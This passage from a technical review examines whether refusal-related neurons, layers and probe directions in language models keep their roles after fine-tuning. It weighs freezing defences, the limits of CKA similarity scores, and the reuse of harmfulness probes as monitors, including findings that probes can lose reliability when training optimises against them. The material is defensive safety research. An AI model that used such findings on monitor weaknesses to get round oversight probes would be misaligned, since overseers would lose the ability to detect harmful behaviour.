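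This use assumes that the same neurons would still rank highest in the variant. The result is encouraging but doesn't establish that assumption, because the researchers retrained the neurons before testing the model. Retraining might restore a role that neurons had lost during fine-tuning, or give it to neurons that had never had it. A better test would compare the old list with a new one made on the variant and with an equally long list of random neurons, all trained in the same way. The method can safely assume that neuron 17 in the variant descends from neuron 17 in the original, since Zhu and colleagues found that fine-tuned models keep their neurons in order.

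Behrouzi and colleagues also report that the list itself is stable. When they retrained the probe with different random seeds, the lists had an average Jaccard overlap of 76.8%. This is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either. For lists of equal length, a Jaccard overlap J corresponds to a shared fraction of

2J / (1 + J) = 1.536 / 1.768 = 0.87

so about 87% of one list is also on the other. With two different sources of harmful prompts, the Jaccard overlap was 90.2%, or a shared fraction of about 95%. The benign prompts were the same both times, which makes it easier for the lists to agree.

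In each comparison, both lists came from the same model with the same weights, so the overlaps measure how reliable the detection method is, not whether neurons keep their roles through training. They could serve as a noise floor. If the list from a fine-tuned variant had a Jaccard overlap of 75% with the original, there would be little reason to think any roles had changed. In Qwen2.5-7B, where changing the seed alone reduced the overlap to 63.3%, even a fairly large change in roles could go unnoticed.

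### Why a frozen component can change its role

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, explain why keeping weights fixed may not be enough. Suppose a layer computes y = f(Wh), where h is its input, W its weights and f an activation function. Between the initial measurement and a later point, its output changes by

Δy = f(Wₜhₜ) − f(W₀h₀)

If we write ΔW for the change in weights and Δh for the change in input, then the change inside the function is exactly

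Wₜhₜ − W₀h₀ = ΔW h₀ + W₀Δh + ΔW Δh

The term ΔW h₀ is weight drift, the effect of new weights on the old input. The term W₀Δh is input drift, the effect of a new input on the old weights. The last term appears only if both change. Peng and colleagues drop it, which is reasonable for small changes, and approximate the change in output as

Δy ≈ f′(W₀h₀) ⊙ (ΔW h₀ + W₀Δh)

where f′ is the slope of the activation function and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Freezing the layer sets ΔW to zero but leaves W₀Δh.

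For example, a neuron might have weights (1, −1) and a ReLU. Before fine-tuning, it receives the input (3, 1) for a harmful request and (1, 1) for a harmless one, so it outputs 2 and 0 respectively. Because it separates the two requests well, a developer decides to freeze its weights.

Training then changes the earlier layers, so the neuron now receives (2, 1.5) for the harmful request and (1.5, 1) for the harmless one. Its weights are still the ones the developer measured, but it outputs 0.5 for both requests and no longer distinguishes them.

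Suppose the developer had let the neuron train as well, and its weights had moved to (1, −0.5). Its output for the harmful request would then be 1.25. The change from the original output of 2 breaks down as

0.5 (weight drift) − 1.5 (input drift) + 0.25 (both) = −0.75

Here the change in weights offsets part of the input drift, so the output for the harmful request stays closer to its old value than it would in the frozen neuron. The outputs for the two requests would still differ slightly, at 1.25 and 1. Freezing a component can therefore keep it from adapting to changes elsewhere. In a real model, the weights could just as well move in a way that makes things worse.

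Freezing every earlier layer too prevents input drift. For a given prompt, the frozen layers then compute exactly what they did before. But their role can still change, because later layers determine how their output affects behaviour. In the network with two hidden units, changing only the final readout made a unit irrelevant while its weights and inputs stayed the same.

Peng and colleagues conclude that a method has to constrain both weights and activations. Their argument is most convincing for methods that freeze part of a network. It is less convincing for methods that limit changes in every layer, because a layer's input for the same prompt changes only if some earlier weights have changed. If all the weight changes are small, the changes in input start small too, although they can build up over dozens of layers.

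Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints (CWAC) restricts weight updates to directions that barely affect a layer's outputs on a set of harmful prompts. During fine-tuning, it also penalises changes in features that its developers associate with refusals. These features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents activations using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

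On Llama-2-7B, 52.5% of responses to malicious prompts were unsafe after ordinary fine-tuning, averaged over three tasks. With CWAC the figure was 10.8%, with no loss of accuracy on those tasks. Either constraint alone was better than most of the other defences, and the combination was best. CWAC still selects both the update directions and the features from measurements made before fine-tuning, so it relies on those features keeping the same meaning along the same directions. Unlike SPPFT, it checks the activations again at every step.

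### Does freezing protect safety?

Peng and colleagues also tested SPPFT, which gives some evidence independent of its developers. They fine-tuned four models to judge whether film reviews are positive, sort news articles by topic, and solve school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, SPPFT reduced the average share of unsafe responses from 52.5% to 24.5% on Llama-2-7B and from 66.0% to 20.2% on Llama-3-8B. It roughly halved the share on Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

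Freezing helped, but the models still responded unsafely to between a fifth and more than a third of malicious prompts. In a test on Llama-2-7B, SPPFT's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning also fell from 32 percentage points to 17 as the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data rose from 5% to 50%.

Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, found a similar pattern when they froze individual weights. They identified the weights most relevant to safety in a safety-trained Llama-2-7B model, then fine-tuned the model on a new task. With nothing frozen, attacks on the resulting model succeeded 53.8% of the time. Freezing 10% of the parameters reduced this to 34.0%, 30% to 21.4%, and 50% to 18.4%.

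WSR-Tune is motivated by the argument that safety information is spread over so many weights that protecting a subset of them is often not enough. It first changes the coordinates used to describe each weight matrix, so that this information is concentrated in fewer coordinates. Freezing 10% of the parameters in the new coordinates reduced the success rate to 14.7%, lower than when half of the parameters were frozen in the original coordinates.

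Ordinary freezing did better in another of their experiments. On the chat version of Llama-2-7B, attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time after fine-tuning on GSM8K. Freezing the important weights in the original coordinates reduced this to 9.2%, and WSR-Tune reduced it to 6.9%. Freezing without changing coordinates therefore achieved about five-sixths of WSR-Tune's reduction.

Results for SN-Tune, an earlier method based on safety neurons, look much worse. In tests by Kim and colleagues, all six models were less safe after SN-Tune than after ordinary full fine-tuning. For Llama-3.1-8B, attacks succeeded 54.4% of the time with SN-Tune and 9.3% without it. Ineffective freezing is very unlikely to explain such a large gap, because it should leave a model about as safe as ordinary fine-tuning does. Kim and colleagues describe SN-Tune as freezing safety neurons, while Behrouzi and colleagues describe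 it as modifying them. The models may therefore have differed in more than their frozen neurons, so these results are weak evidence about freezing.

Freezing can also make it harder for the model to learn the new task. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) describes this as an inherent limit of such methods. In tests by Peng and colleagues, the loss of accuracy depended heavily on the task. SPPFT lowered accuracy by at most five points on film reviews, but by 14 to 34 points on GSM8K, where Llama-2-7B fell from 70.8% to 38.3%. Solving maths problems in several steps may require changes in the middle layers, while a model can learn to classify reviews by changing other layers.

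But the size of that loss is uncertain. Kim and colleagues reached only 41.2% on GSM8K with ordinary fine-tuning of the same chat model, so the 70.8% baseline for SPPFT is unusually high. Two defences that don't freeze layers also fell below 35% in tests by Peng and colleagues. When Kim and colleagues froze important weights throughout the network, accuracy dropped by less than one point. The loss may therefore come from freezing whole layers rather than from freezing itself.

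When freezing fails to protect safety, the initial measurement may have missed weights that matter, as Kim and colleagues argue. Input drift may also have changed what the frozen components do, or the rest of the model may have overridden them. Lee and colleagues found that freezing safety layers can preserve refusals when the data contain a few harmful examples but fails with more. When it failed, the depth from which they could recover refusals moved above the frozen layers.

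All of these problems show up as fewer refusals, so a safety score alone isn't enough to distinguish them. Researchers also need to measure the components again after training. In *Surgery*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this for attention heads. Heads often give a large share of their attention to a single token, usually the first, and the researchers recorded whether each head does this more on harmful answers or on refusals. After fine-tuning on harmless data, 553 heads did it more on harmful answers, compared with 580 when half the data were harmful.

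More than 27 heads could have switched, since switches in opposite directions cancel out in the net difference. The figure also comes from comparing separate training runs, and it describes how heads respond rather than what they cause. Still, it is a reason to doubt that labels assigned before training will fit every head afterwards regardless of the training data. Some newer methods therefore try to predict which components will be needed during training, or identify them again at intervals.

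## Comparing whole layers before and after fine-tuning with CKA

Measuring every head and neuron again after fine-tuning takes a lot of computation. Treating each layer as one component and comparing its activations before and after fine-tuning takes much less. The usual score for this comparison is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019. It runs from 0 to 1 and requires only the two models and a set of prompts. A developer who froze the middle layers to protect refusals might compute it for those layers, but because of how CKA is calculated, a score of 0.99 wouldn't show that they still do the same job.

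### What the formula compares

Run the same prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning, and record one activation vector per prompt at the chosen layer. Let X be the table of old vectors, with a row for each prompt and a column for each dimension, and let Y be the table of new ones. Subtract each column's average, so that every column is centred on zero. Linear CKA is then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

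where ‖A‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of A. Apart from a factor for the number of prompts, XᵀX and YᵀY contain the variances and covariances within each model. YᵀX contains the covariances between new dimensions and old ones. If no new dimension correlates with any old one, the score is 0.

XXᵀ is a table of the dot products between every pair of prompts' vectors in the old model, and YYᵀ is the same table for the new model. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding up the products gives ‖YᵀX‖². CKA is therefore the cosine between the two tables, and it depends only on how each model's prompt vectors lie relative to one another.

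Rotating a layer leaves those relations alone. For any rotation matrix R,

(XR)(XR)ᵀ = XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ

so the score doesn't change. In the network with two hidden units, CKA between the hidden layer at 0 degrees and at 90 degrees is 1, although by then the old readout contains no signal and ablating unit 1 has no effect. This invariance makes sense for someone who wants to know whether a layer holds the same information, because later weights can undo a rotation of the residual stream. But it means that CKA cannot show whether a refusal direction has moved.

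If fine-tuning only adds the same vector to a layer's output on every prompt, centring removes that vector when it subtracts the averages, and CKA stays at 1. Arditi and colleagues made models refuse harmless requests by adding a single fixed vector, so CKA could be 1 for a layer whose change makes the model refuse nearly everything.

### What a score of 0.9999 can hide

Suppose a layer's activations vary along only two independent directions. One reflects the topic of the request and has variance 100. The other separates harmful from harmless requests and has variance 1. Fine-tuning leaves the first alone and replaces the second with something unrelated, which also has variance 1. Dividing by the number of prompts, XᵀX and YᵀY both have 100 and 1 on the diagonal, while YᵀX has 100 and 0. So

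CKA = 100² / (100² + 1²) = 10,000 / 10,001 ≈ 0.9999

The layer no longer contains any information about harmfulness, so no later layer can recover it from there, yet the score is almost perfect.

The score is this insensitive because it weights each direction by the square of its variance. If the lost direction had variance 10 instead of 1, CKA would still be 0.99. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) derives a similar result for a version of CKA based on the distances between inputs. If a small random change is divided by the overall spread of the distances, the score drops by about half the square of that ratio. A change a tenth as large as the spread therefore lowers the score by about 0.005.

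A low score can also mislead. If fine-tuning kept the harmfulness direction and replaced the topic direction, CKA would be 1/10,001, or about 0.0001, even though the distinction that matters for safety would be intact. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) proves more generally that irrelevant noise lowers the CKA between two otherwise identical representations.

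### Which layers change most

The idea that fine-tuning mostly changes the top of a network comes from work on BERT, an early Google transformer that researchers usually fine-tuned for one narrow task. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) used a method closely related to CKA. They computed the cosine similarity between every pair of 5,000 tokens in the original model and in the fine-tuned one, then correlated the two sets of similarities. After training on reading comprehension, or on judging whether one sentence implies another, the 12-layer model differed from the original mainly in its top layers. After training on dependency parsing (working out a sentence's grammatical structure), it differed from about layer 5 upwards.

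Other studies from the period found the same general pattern. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) compared attention patterns and found the largest changes in the last two layers for every task but one. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) found that even the higher layers stayed fairly close to the original, with correlations above 0.5. But BERT was small, and training it to sort sentences into a few categories is very different from alignment fine-tuning.

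The pattern does seem to hold for supervised fine-tuning of larger models. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared the base and SFT versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They chose models with a published SFT checkpoint so that later preference training would not affect the comparison. In the 32-billion-parameter model, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer.

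They also measured how far the average activation had moved, which CKA ignores because it centres the activations. In the same model, this shift was below 1 in most layers but rose above 12 in the last five, where CKA alone would have suggested a fairly modest change.

CKA can also compare a model's layers with one another. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to find layers where the representation changes abruptly, and reports that fine-tuning is most likely to modify these layers. If so, CKA could help predict where activations will change, but not identify what the layers do.

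### Reinforcement learning

The highest CKA scores come from RL. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) studied two stages of training that follow pretraining. Mid-training continues ordinary training on about 27 billion tokens with a large share of maths, code and science, and RL then trains the model on problems from those subjects. They computed CKA at every layer of three models with about 8 billion parameters each, using 200 prompts each from Wikipedia, general web text and the GSM8K maths problems.

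CKA between the mid-trained model and the same model after RL stayed above 0.998 at every layer. Mid-training had much larger effects, and the most affected layers varied from model to model. The table shows the lowest CKA scores that Runwal and colleagues report, along with the share of attempts at 200 held-out maths problems that each model got right.

| | Granite-3.3 | Llama-3.1 | Nemotron-H |
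|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest CKA, base to mid-trained | about 0.63 | about 0.71 | about 0.41 |
| Where it occurred | last layer, maths | layer 29, web text | layer 48, maths |
| Lowest CKA, mid-trained to RL | 0.9997 | 0.9996 | 0.9993 |
| Correct: base | 16.9% | 2.6% | 66.6% |
| Correct: mid-trained | 75.5% | 43.1% | 61.6% |
| Correct: after RL | 79.5% | 64.6% | 83.0% |

CKA can be a poor guide to changes in behaviour, as Nemotron-H shows. Mid-training reduced CKA to 0.41 and lowered the success rate by 5 points, though it also raised the median answer length from 452 tokens to 1,928. RL raised the success rate by 21 points but left CKA above 0.999, which on its own would suggest that RL had changed almost nothing.

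The 0.998 figure applies only to RL that follows mid-training. Runwal and colleagues also ran RL directly on base models and found weight changes of a similar size, but they report no CKA for those runs. The comparison labelled as base against RL in their plots covers mid-training and RL together.

The high scores may also be due more to how gently they trained than to RL in general. Their RL used a learning rate a hundred times lower than mid-training, ran for 1,000 steps instead of 25,000, and changed the weights hundreds of times less. It rewarded the model for solving problems, so the result doesn't show what happens when RL trains a model to refuse.

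RL can have much larger effects. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RL to reason and then call external tools. When users asked for a tool that the model didn't have, it behaved as if the tool existed 34.8% of the time before training and 90.2% afterwards. On tool-use prompts, they describe a smooth decline in CKA with depth, without sudden drops at isolated layers. The outputs of the attention blocks and MLPs followed the same trend as the residual stream, with the MLP outputs changing slightly more.

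This description is hard to reconcile with another of their analyses of the same model, where CKA drops sharply to about 0.86–0.88 within the first few layers on both tool and maths prompts. Perhaps the curve is steep at first and gentle afterwards. Either way, the early layers changed, which doesn't match the BERT findings.

In a separate run, Yin and colleagues trained the original model with RL on GSM8K alone. CKA stayed above 0.9 at every layer on maths prompts, but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers on tool prompts. The model also invented tools more often, although its training had not involved tools. Merchant and colleagues had found the reverse in BERT, whose representations changed less for sentences unlike the training data. So a high CKA score on prompts like the training data doesn't show how much the representations of other prompts changed. Neither RL study computed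 CKA on harmful requests, which would be the most important comparison for a method that protects refusals.

*Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Lundstrom-Imanov, 2026) reports that the middle layers change most, with CKA scores of 0.41 to 0.61 across ten open models trained on several tasks in turn. There are good reasons not to rely on this result. The paper also reports results from fine-tuning ten closed models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 High, without explaining how the author had access to train them. It names no hardware, although the largest open model has 1.6 trillion parameters. Its table of CKA scores covers only the middle layers, so they can't be compared with the early and late layers.

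### Do the layers that change most matter most?

Even a crude measure of change would be useful if it identified the layers that perform the task. Li and colleagues tested whether it does in GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B. They fine-tuned each model to classify the sentiment of reviews, answer questions about a passage, or translate from English to French, using two datasets for each task.

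They mainly measured change by how far each head's attention had shifted, averaged over the heads in a layer. They also computed CKA, which was lowest in roughly the last tenth of the layers in every model.

To find the important components, they used a version of attribution patching that scores connections, or edges. They took the replacement activations from corrupted prompts with the crucial words hidden, such as "tedious" in a negative film review, and kept the 400 highest-scoring edges.

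These edges seem to matter, since the models kept at least 90% of their performance with all other edges set to zero. When the researchers actually patched these edges, performance fell by 79–86%, compared with 44–67% for random ones. The exact ranking is less certain, because in GPT-2, using a different filler to hide the crucial words gave edge scores that correlated with the original ones at only 0.71 to 0.72.

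The important edges were concentrated in a few layers, and many layers had almost none. Changes in attention were spread more evenly, and the layers where attention changed most were largely not the ones where important edges were concentrated. Li and colleagues describe the relationship as weak, but they only compare the two profiles layer by layer and give no correlation coefficient, so their data support the claim that the two often differ but not a precise estimate of how much.

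Zhao and colleagues found a related mismatch. Ordinary SFT changed the top layers most, but LoRA adapters on OLMo2-7B worked best when placed only in the middle layers. The model then scored 37.5% on GSM8K, compared with 28% with adapters on every layer. Training only the bottom or top fifth of the network made performance worse.

These results count against using CKA to decide which layers to protect. But they don't show that the important components kept their roles, because Li and colleagues identified those components only in the fine-tuned models. A layer with many important edges and little change in attention may have had the same role before fine-tuning, or later layers may have started using its output during fine-tuning. Distinguishing these cases would require the same edge scores for the original model.

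One of Li and colleagues' experiments comes closer to testing whether roles persist. They found the components that mattered for two tasks, froze them, and trained the rest of the model on one of the tasks. In all nine combinations they tried, the model did better on the other task than it did after ordinary fine-tuning, by a relative 2% to 84%. So the frozen components may already have been useful for that other task before training. But freezing any part of a model limits how much training can change it, and they don't report what happens when they freeze the same number of random components.

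### The case against CKA and the case for it

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) collect several published criticisms of CKA. The score is sensitive to some changes that don't affect what a network does. It can be high merely because both networks received the same inputs, and it can approach its maximum when there are too few prompts for the number of dimensions. According to an analytical proof by Braun and colleagues, two networks can also have similar representations without functioning similarly, and vice versa.

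The problem with small samples is easy to reproduce. Fill X and Y with independent random numbers, so that they have nothing in common. With n prompts and d dimensions, their CKA will be about

d / (d + n)

With 200 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated sets of random vectors have a CKA score of about 0.95. Random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so both tables of dot products have large entries on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, which reduces the inflation. The inflation is also unlikely to explain the main contrast in *PRISM*, since the same procedure with the same number of prompts gave scores as low as 0.41. But the paper's stability check, which recomputed the score on random halves of the prompts, could not have detected the inflation, because it affects smaller samples too.

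Usama and Chang's own experiments compared different language models on 800 reasoning problems. Pairs of models with random weights averaged a CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained pairs. Much of the similarity must therefore come from the architecture and the inputs. Trained pairs also scored higher on problems where their answers differed (0.951) than where they agreed (0.906).

They then looked in the models' activations for information about whether a model would answer correctly. A probe trained on one model could predict whether another would answer correctly with 66% accuracy, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Erasing that information changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of the answers, so the models shared it but it had little effect on what they answered. These figures come from separately trained models. A model has far more in common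 with its fine-tuned version, but similar activations don't necessarily have similar effects there either.

The evidence on whether CKA tracks changes in function is mixed. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes experiments in which researchers altered several layers to produce CKA scores chosen in advance, with almost no effect on behaviour. In tests on BERT and an image model, changes in behaviour generally correlated better with orthogonal Procrustes than with CKA. Procrustes finds the best rotation between two representations and measures the remaining distance. In another study, which deleted neurons from image models, CKA and Procrustes both tracked the damage better than an older family of measures did, but no measure was consistently best.

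The main argument for CKA is its stability. *POUR* (2025), a paper about making models forget selected data, proves that the score stays at 1 when a representation is rotated or uniformly scaled, and changes only slightly when it is mildly stretched. It argues that CKA is a reliable way to compare representations because the similarities between inputs are far more stable across training runs than the raw coordinates are. This is a good reason to prefer CKA to comparing activations number by number, especially between separately trained networks. It doesn't answer the objection about function, because a score that barely changes under small distortions can also miss the loss of a small but important direction. The neuron-deletion study is better evidence for CKA, because the score did track the damage there.

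### Choosing prompts that could reveal a lost role

How much CKA can reveal about refusals depends heavily on the prompts. Suppose a layer has 4,096 dimensions, each with variance 1 within the harmful and harmless groups of prompts, and the two groups' averages are 16 apart. If fine-tuning removed that distance and changed nothing else, CKA would stay at 1 on Wikipedia text, which has no harmful requests to separate. On an even mix of harmful and harmless requests, with enough prompts to make sampling error negligible, it would fall to 0.70.

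But if just one of the other directions had variance 1,000, the score on the same mix would be 0.998. Such a direction is plausible, since Elhage and colleagues found extreme values in a few dozen coordinates of the residual stream. Those values would have to vary between prompts to produce a high variance, though. Runwal and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues averaged activations over all the tokens in a prompt, which could further hide a change that affects only the last few tokens before the answer.

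A developer can make the test more sensitive by using both kinds of request, recording activations at the final token, and removing the few directions with the largest variance before computing the score. A sharp drop in a layer's score would then be a good reason to measure its components again. If the score stays high, the layer probably still separates the two kinds of request, but only an intervention can show whether refusals still depend on that separation.

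## Probes and directions after fine-tuning

CKA summarises a whole layer, so it can miss a change in the one direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. Probes and differences in means look at that direction alone. A researcher who fitted a probe before fine-tuning can run three tests on the fine-tuned model:

1. Refit the probe. A new probe, trained on the new activations, shows whether the model still encodes the distinction in a form that a linear classifier can read.
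2. Reuse the old probe. Its accuracy on the new activations shows whether the old direction still separates the requests.
3. Compare the directions. The rotation shows how far the direction has moved, but not whether the old one still works.

Methods that anchor a direction measure activations along it throughout training, so they depend on that direction continuing to work. A refitted probe can't show that the original direction still works, as the example of the network with two hidden units showed.

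Researchers usually score probes by AUC, also written AUROC. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It depends only on how the probe ranks requests. If fine-tuning adds the same vector to every activation, all the scores shift by the same amount and the AUC stays the same, but a monitor that flags every request scoring above zero might then flag none.

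### Reusing a probe on a model's successors

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) ran all three tests on four base models and two successors of each. One successor was a distilled reasoning model, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on about 800,000 examples curated with the larger DeepSeek-R1. The other was the chat model that the base model's developer released.

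The prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts in which both kinds contain alarming words. One safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process, and its unsafe counterpart asks how to kill a person. Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups by type, then trained each probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth. The table gives the AUC of the old and new probes, and how far the difference in means between unsafe and safe prompts rotated.

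| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.878 | 0.908 | 0.899 | 0.931 |
| Distilled model, old probe | 0.875 | 0.897 | 0.903 | 0.942 |
| Distilled model, new probe | 0.881 | 0.930 | 0.923 | 0.958 |
| Distilled model, rotation | 34.9° | 35.1° | 31.2° | 30.5° |
| Chat model, old probe | 0.872 | 0.925 | 0.926 | 0.938 |
| Chat model, new probe | 0.899 | 0.948 | 0.951 | 0.948 |
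| Chat model, rotation | 33.6° | 24.2° | 17.4° | 17.1° |

The direction rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the old probe's AUC changed little, by between −0.011 and +0.027. The size of the rotation poorly predicted the change in AUC. Tsatsos also tested the probes on 1,974 prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark not used to train them, and there the AUC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053.

The loss from reusing a probe is slightly larger than these figures suggest, because the two kinds of prompt are easier to tell apart in the successors than in the base models. On every successor, a new probe scored higher than the old one, by 0.006 to 0.033. The estimates are also uncertain. For the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 95% interval includes a loss of 0.045, and the true uncertainty is larger because the eight training sets overlap.

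Distillation seems to have rotated directions in general, without singling out safety, so a rotation of 35 degrees does not necessarily mean that the model's representation of safety was damaged. Tsatsos compared the safety direction with 38 control directions built from labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five came from splitting the eight groups of prompts into two halves in every possible way. The other three used the prompt's length, whether it began with "How", and whether it had a capitalised word after the first. Under distillation, the control directions rotated by similar amounts to the safety direction. The safety direction moved slightly more than all 35 splits in three of the model families and slightly less in the fourth, while the length direction moved further than the safety direction in all four.

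### Why the old probe keeps working

Simple geometry already predicts a small loss. Suppose a probe's scores for safe and unsafe prompts follow two bell curves with the same spread, and their averages are d spreads apart. Then

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the activations form two equally round clouds and the direction between them rotates by an angle θ, the gap that the old probe measures shrinks to cos θ of its full size. The spread stays the same, because a round cloud has the same width from every side. The old probe therefore keeps a share cos θ of the separation that a new probe would find. At 30 degrees that is 87%, enough to turn an AUC of 0.95 into one of 0.92.

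For the distilled models, this formula predicts that the old probe would keep 0.82 to 0.86 of the separation, but the probe kept 0.88 to 0.98. Real clouds of activations aren't round, and a probe measures only how far an activation lies along the probe's weight vector, so movement at right angles to that vector doesn't affect the score.

Suppose requests vary a lot along the old safety direction and hardly at all along a second direction, and fine-tuning tilts the whole pattern by 30 degrees towards the second. Each request's coordinate along the old direction then shrinks by the same 13%. The gap between the groups and the spread within them shrink together, so the ranking of the requests is unchanged and the old probe separates the groups as well as before. If part of the real rotation was like this, the old probe would keep more separation than the formula predicts.

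This explanation fits the data, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the small loss of AUC itself. The excess over the prediction was between 0.06 and 0.16, with an uncertainty in each family of 0.10 to 0.19. Across the four families, it was just distinguishable from zero (p = 0.035). In the chat models, the old probe kept more than predicted in two families and less in the other two.

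### What the probes were reading

Tsatsos trained classifiers on the text of the prompts alone to test whether the probes for harmful requests were doing little more than detecting keywords. If so, the probes' survival would show only that the fine-tuned model still represents words in the same way. The best classifier, which used short sequences of characters, reached an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, compared with 0.878 to 0.931 for the probes on the base models, so the probes must have used information beyond surface wording.

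The probes' advantage over the text classifier was smaller on OR-Bench, where the classifier scored 0.640 and the probes 0.669 to 0.840. The probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, but also 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of those benign prompts. The representation that survived fine-tuning therefore partly reflected how harmful a request sounds.

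The threshold carried over badly too. One that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. A developer who reuses a probe as a monitor would have to recalibrate it, even if it still ranks requests well. Tsatsos also did not measure refusals or intervene on activations, so the results don't show whether the direction still affects how the successors answer.

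### The fixed direction in DiRL

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Xia, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiRL, a method that relies on an old direction during training. DiRL extends GRPO, a form of RL in which the model writes several answers to each problem and learns from how their rewards compare. Some RL methods add a bonus for answers that differ from the others, to keep the model exploring. DiRL aims to give that bonus only when the difference comes from new reasoning rather than variations on memorised material.

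Before training starts, Xia and colleagues run the model on reasoning problems and on prompts that call for factual recall. They subtract the average final-layer activation for the recall prompts from the average for the reasoning problems, which gives a direction k. During training, DiRL averages the activations over each answer and takes the dot product with k. The reward r then becomes

r + λ₊ν if the dot product is positive

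r − λ₋ν otherwise

where ν, between 0 and 1, measures how far the update that the answer would cause differs from the updates for reasoning answers, and λ₊ and λ₋ set the strength of the adjustment. A correct answer on the recall side of k can therefore earn less than an equally correct one on the reasoning side.

DiRL computes k once and never updates it. The researchers argue that this is safe because GRPO's KL penalty, which discourages the model's output probabilities from moving away from those of a reference model, should preserve the geometry of the residual stream. The penalty doesn't guarantee this in general. The network with two hidden units gives the same output at every angle, so a KL penalty would stay at zero while the direction rotated by 90 degrees. The argument is stronger for the final layer, where DiRL takes its direction. Only the output matrix comes after that layer,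 so unless the matrix also changes, the activations can't rotate far without changing the probabilities.

On the MATH500 benchmark, DiRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 64.6% with ordinary GRPO to 68.5% for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, and from 77.4% to 83.0% for one with 4 billion. Even with these gains, the fixed direction could have guided exploration usefully early in training and lost its meaning later. DiRL sorts answers by whether the dot product is above zero, so it is also sensitive to shifts that AUC ignores. If training moved all activations slightly along k, more answers would count as reasoning even if the model reasoned no more than before.

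Reusing a probe is even harder when training optimises against it. A frozen probe used as a training target can become unreliable within a few steps, while a refitted probe still detects the property, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found for harmfulness.

### A large rotation after reinforcement learning

Nabi tested whether a direction like DiRL's stays fixed, but did not run DiRL itself. Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public checkpoint that someone else had trained with GRPO on GSM8K maths problems. The prompts were 200 maths problems and 200 factual questions with similar length distributions.

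Averaged over the 28 layers, the cosine between the old and new differences in means was 0.453, or a rotation of about 63 degrees. The cosine between the weights of separately fitted probes was almost the same, at 0.445. The cosine was high in the first few layers, fell to 0.17 around layer 15 and partly recovered after that. New probes on the GRPO checkpoint still reached an AUROC of 1.00 and an accuracy of 99.5%.

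This doesn't necessarily contradict DiRL's assumption, because Nabi refitted the probes and compared their directions but never reused an old probe. If the two groups of activations formed round clouds, an accuracy of 99.5% would put their averages about 5.2 standard deviations apart. Along an old direction at 63 degrees to the new one (a cosine of 0.45), they would still be 2.3 standard deviations apart, for an AUC of about 0.95. Where the cosine was 0.17, the AUC would be about 0.74. Real activations may separate better or worse than round clouds, but when the groups are this far apart, a cosine of 0.45 doesn't rule out a usable old direction.

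The new probes' perfect score is also weak evidence that the model preserved a distinction between reasoning and recall. A classifier that used only the words in the prompts reached an AUROC of 0.991. Maths problems and trivia questions have such different vocabularies that a probe could succeed as long as the activations still reflect the words. Vocabulary is much less help on XSTest.

The size of the rotation is uncertain for other reasons. Without control directions, Nabi can't rule out that the whole representation rotated, as it did in the distilled models. Nabi also computed the cosines from unscaled activations, in which a few very large coordinates can dominate. When Tsatsos did the same calculation without scaling, the cosines for a single pair of models ranged from 0.63 to 0.99, depending on which prompts were held out. All of this concerns one model with 0.6 billion parameters,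 far smaller than those in most work on refusal.

The most important thing to check is which model the public checkpoint was trained from. Qwen has released both a pretrained and a post-trained version of Qwen3-0.6B. Nabi describes the checkpoint as GRPO applied to the base model, but did not train it and treats its training history as unknown. If it was trained from the post-trained version and Nabi compared it with the pretrained one, the measured rotation would include the effects of Qwen's own post-training, and GRPO might be responsible for very little of it.

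### Checkpoints that barely move

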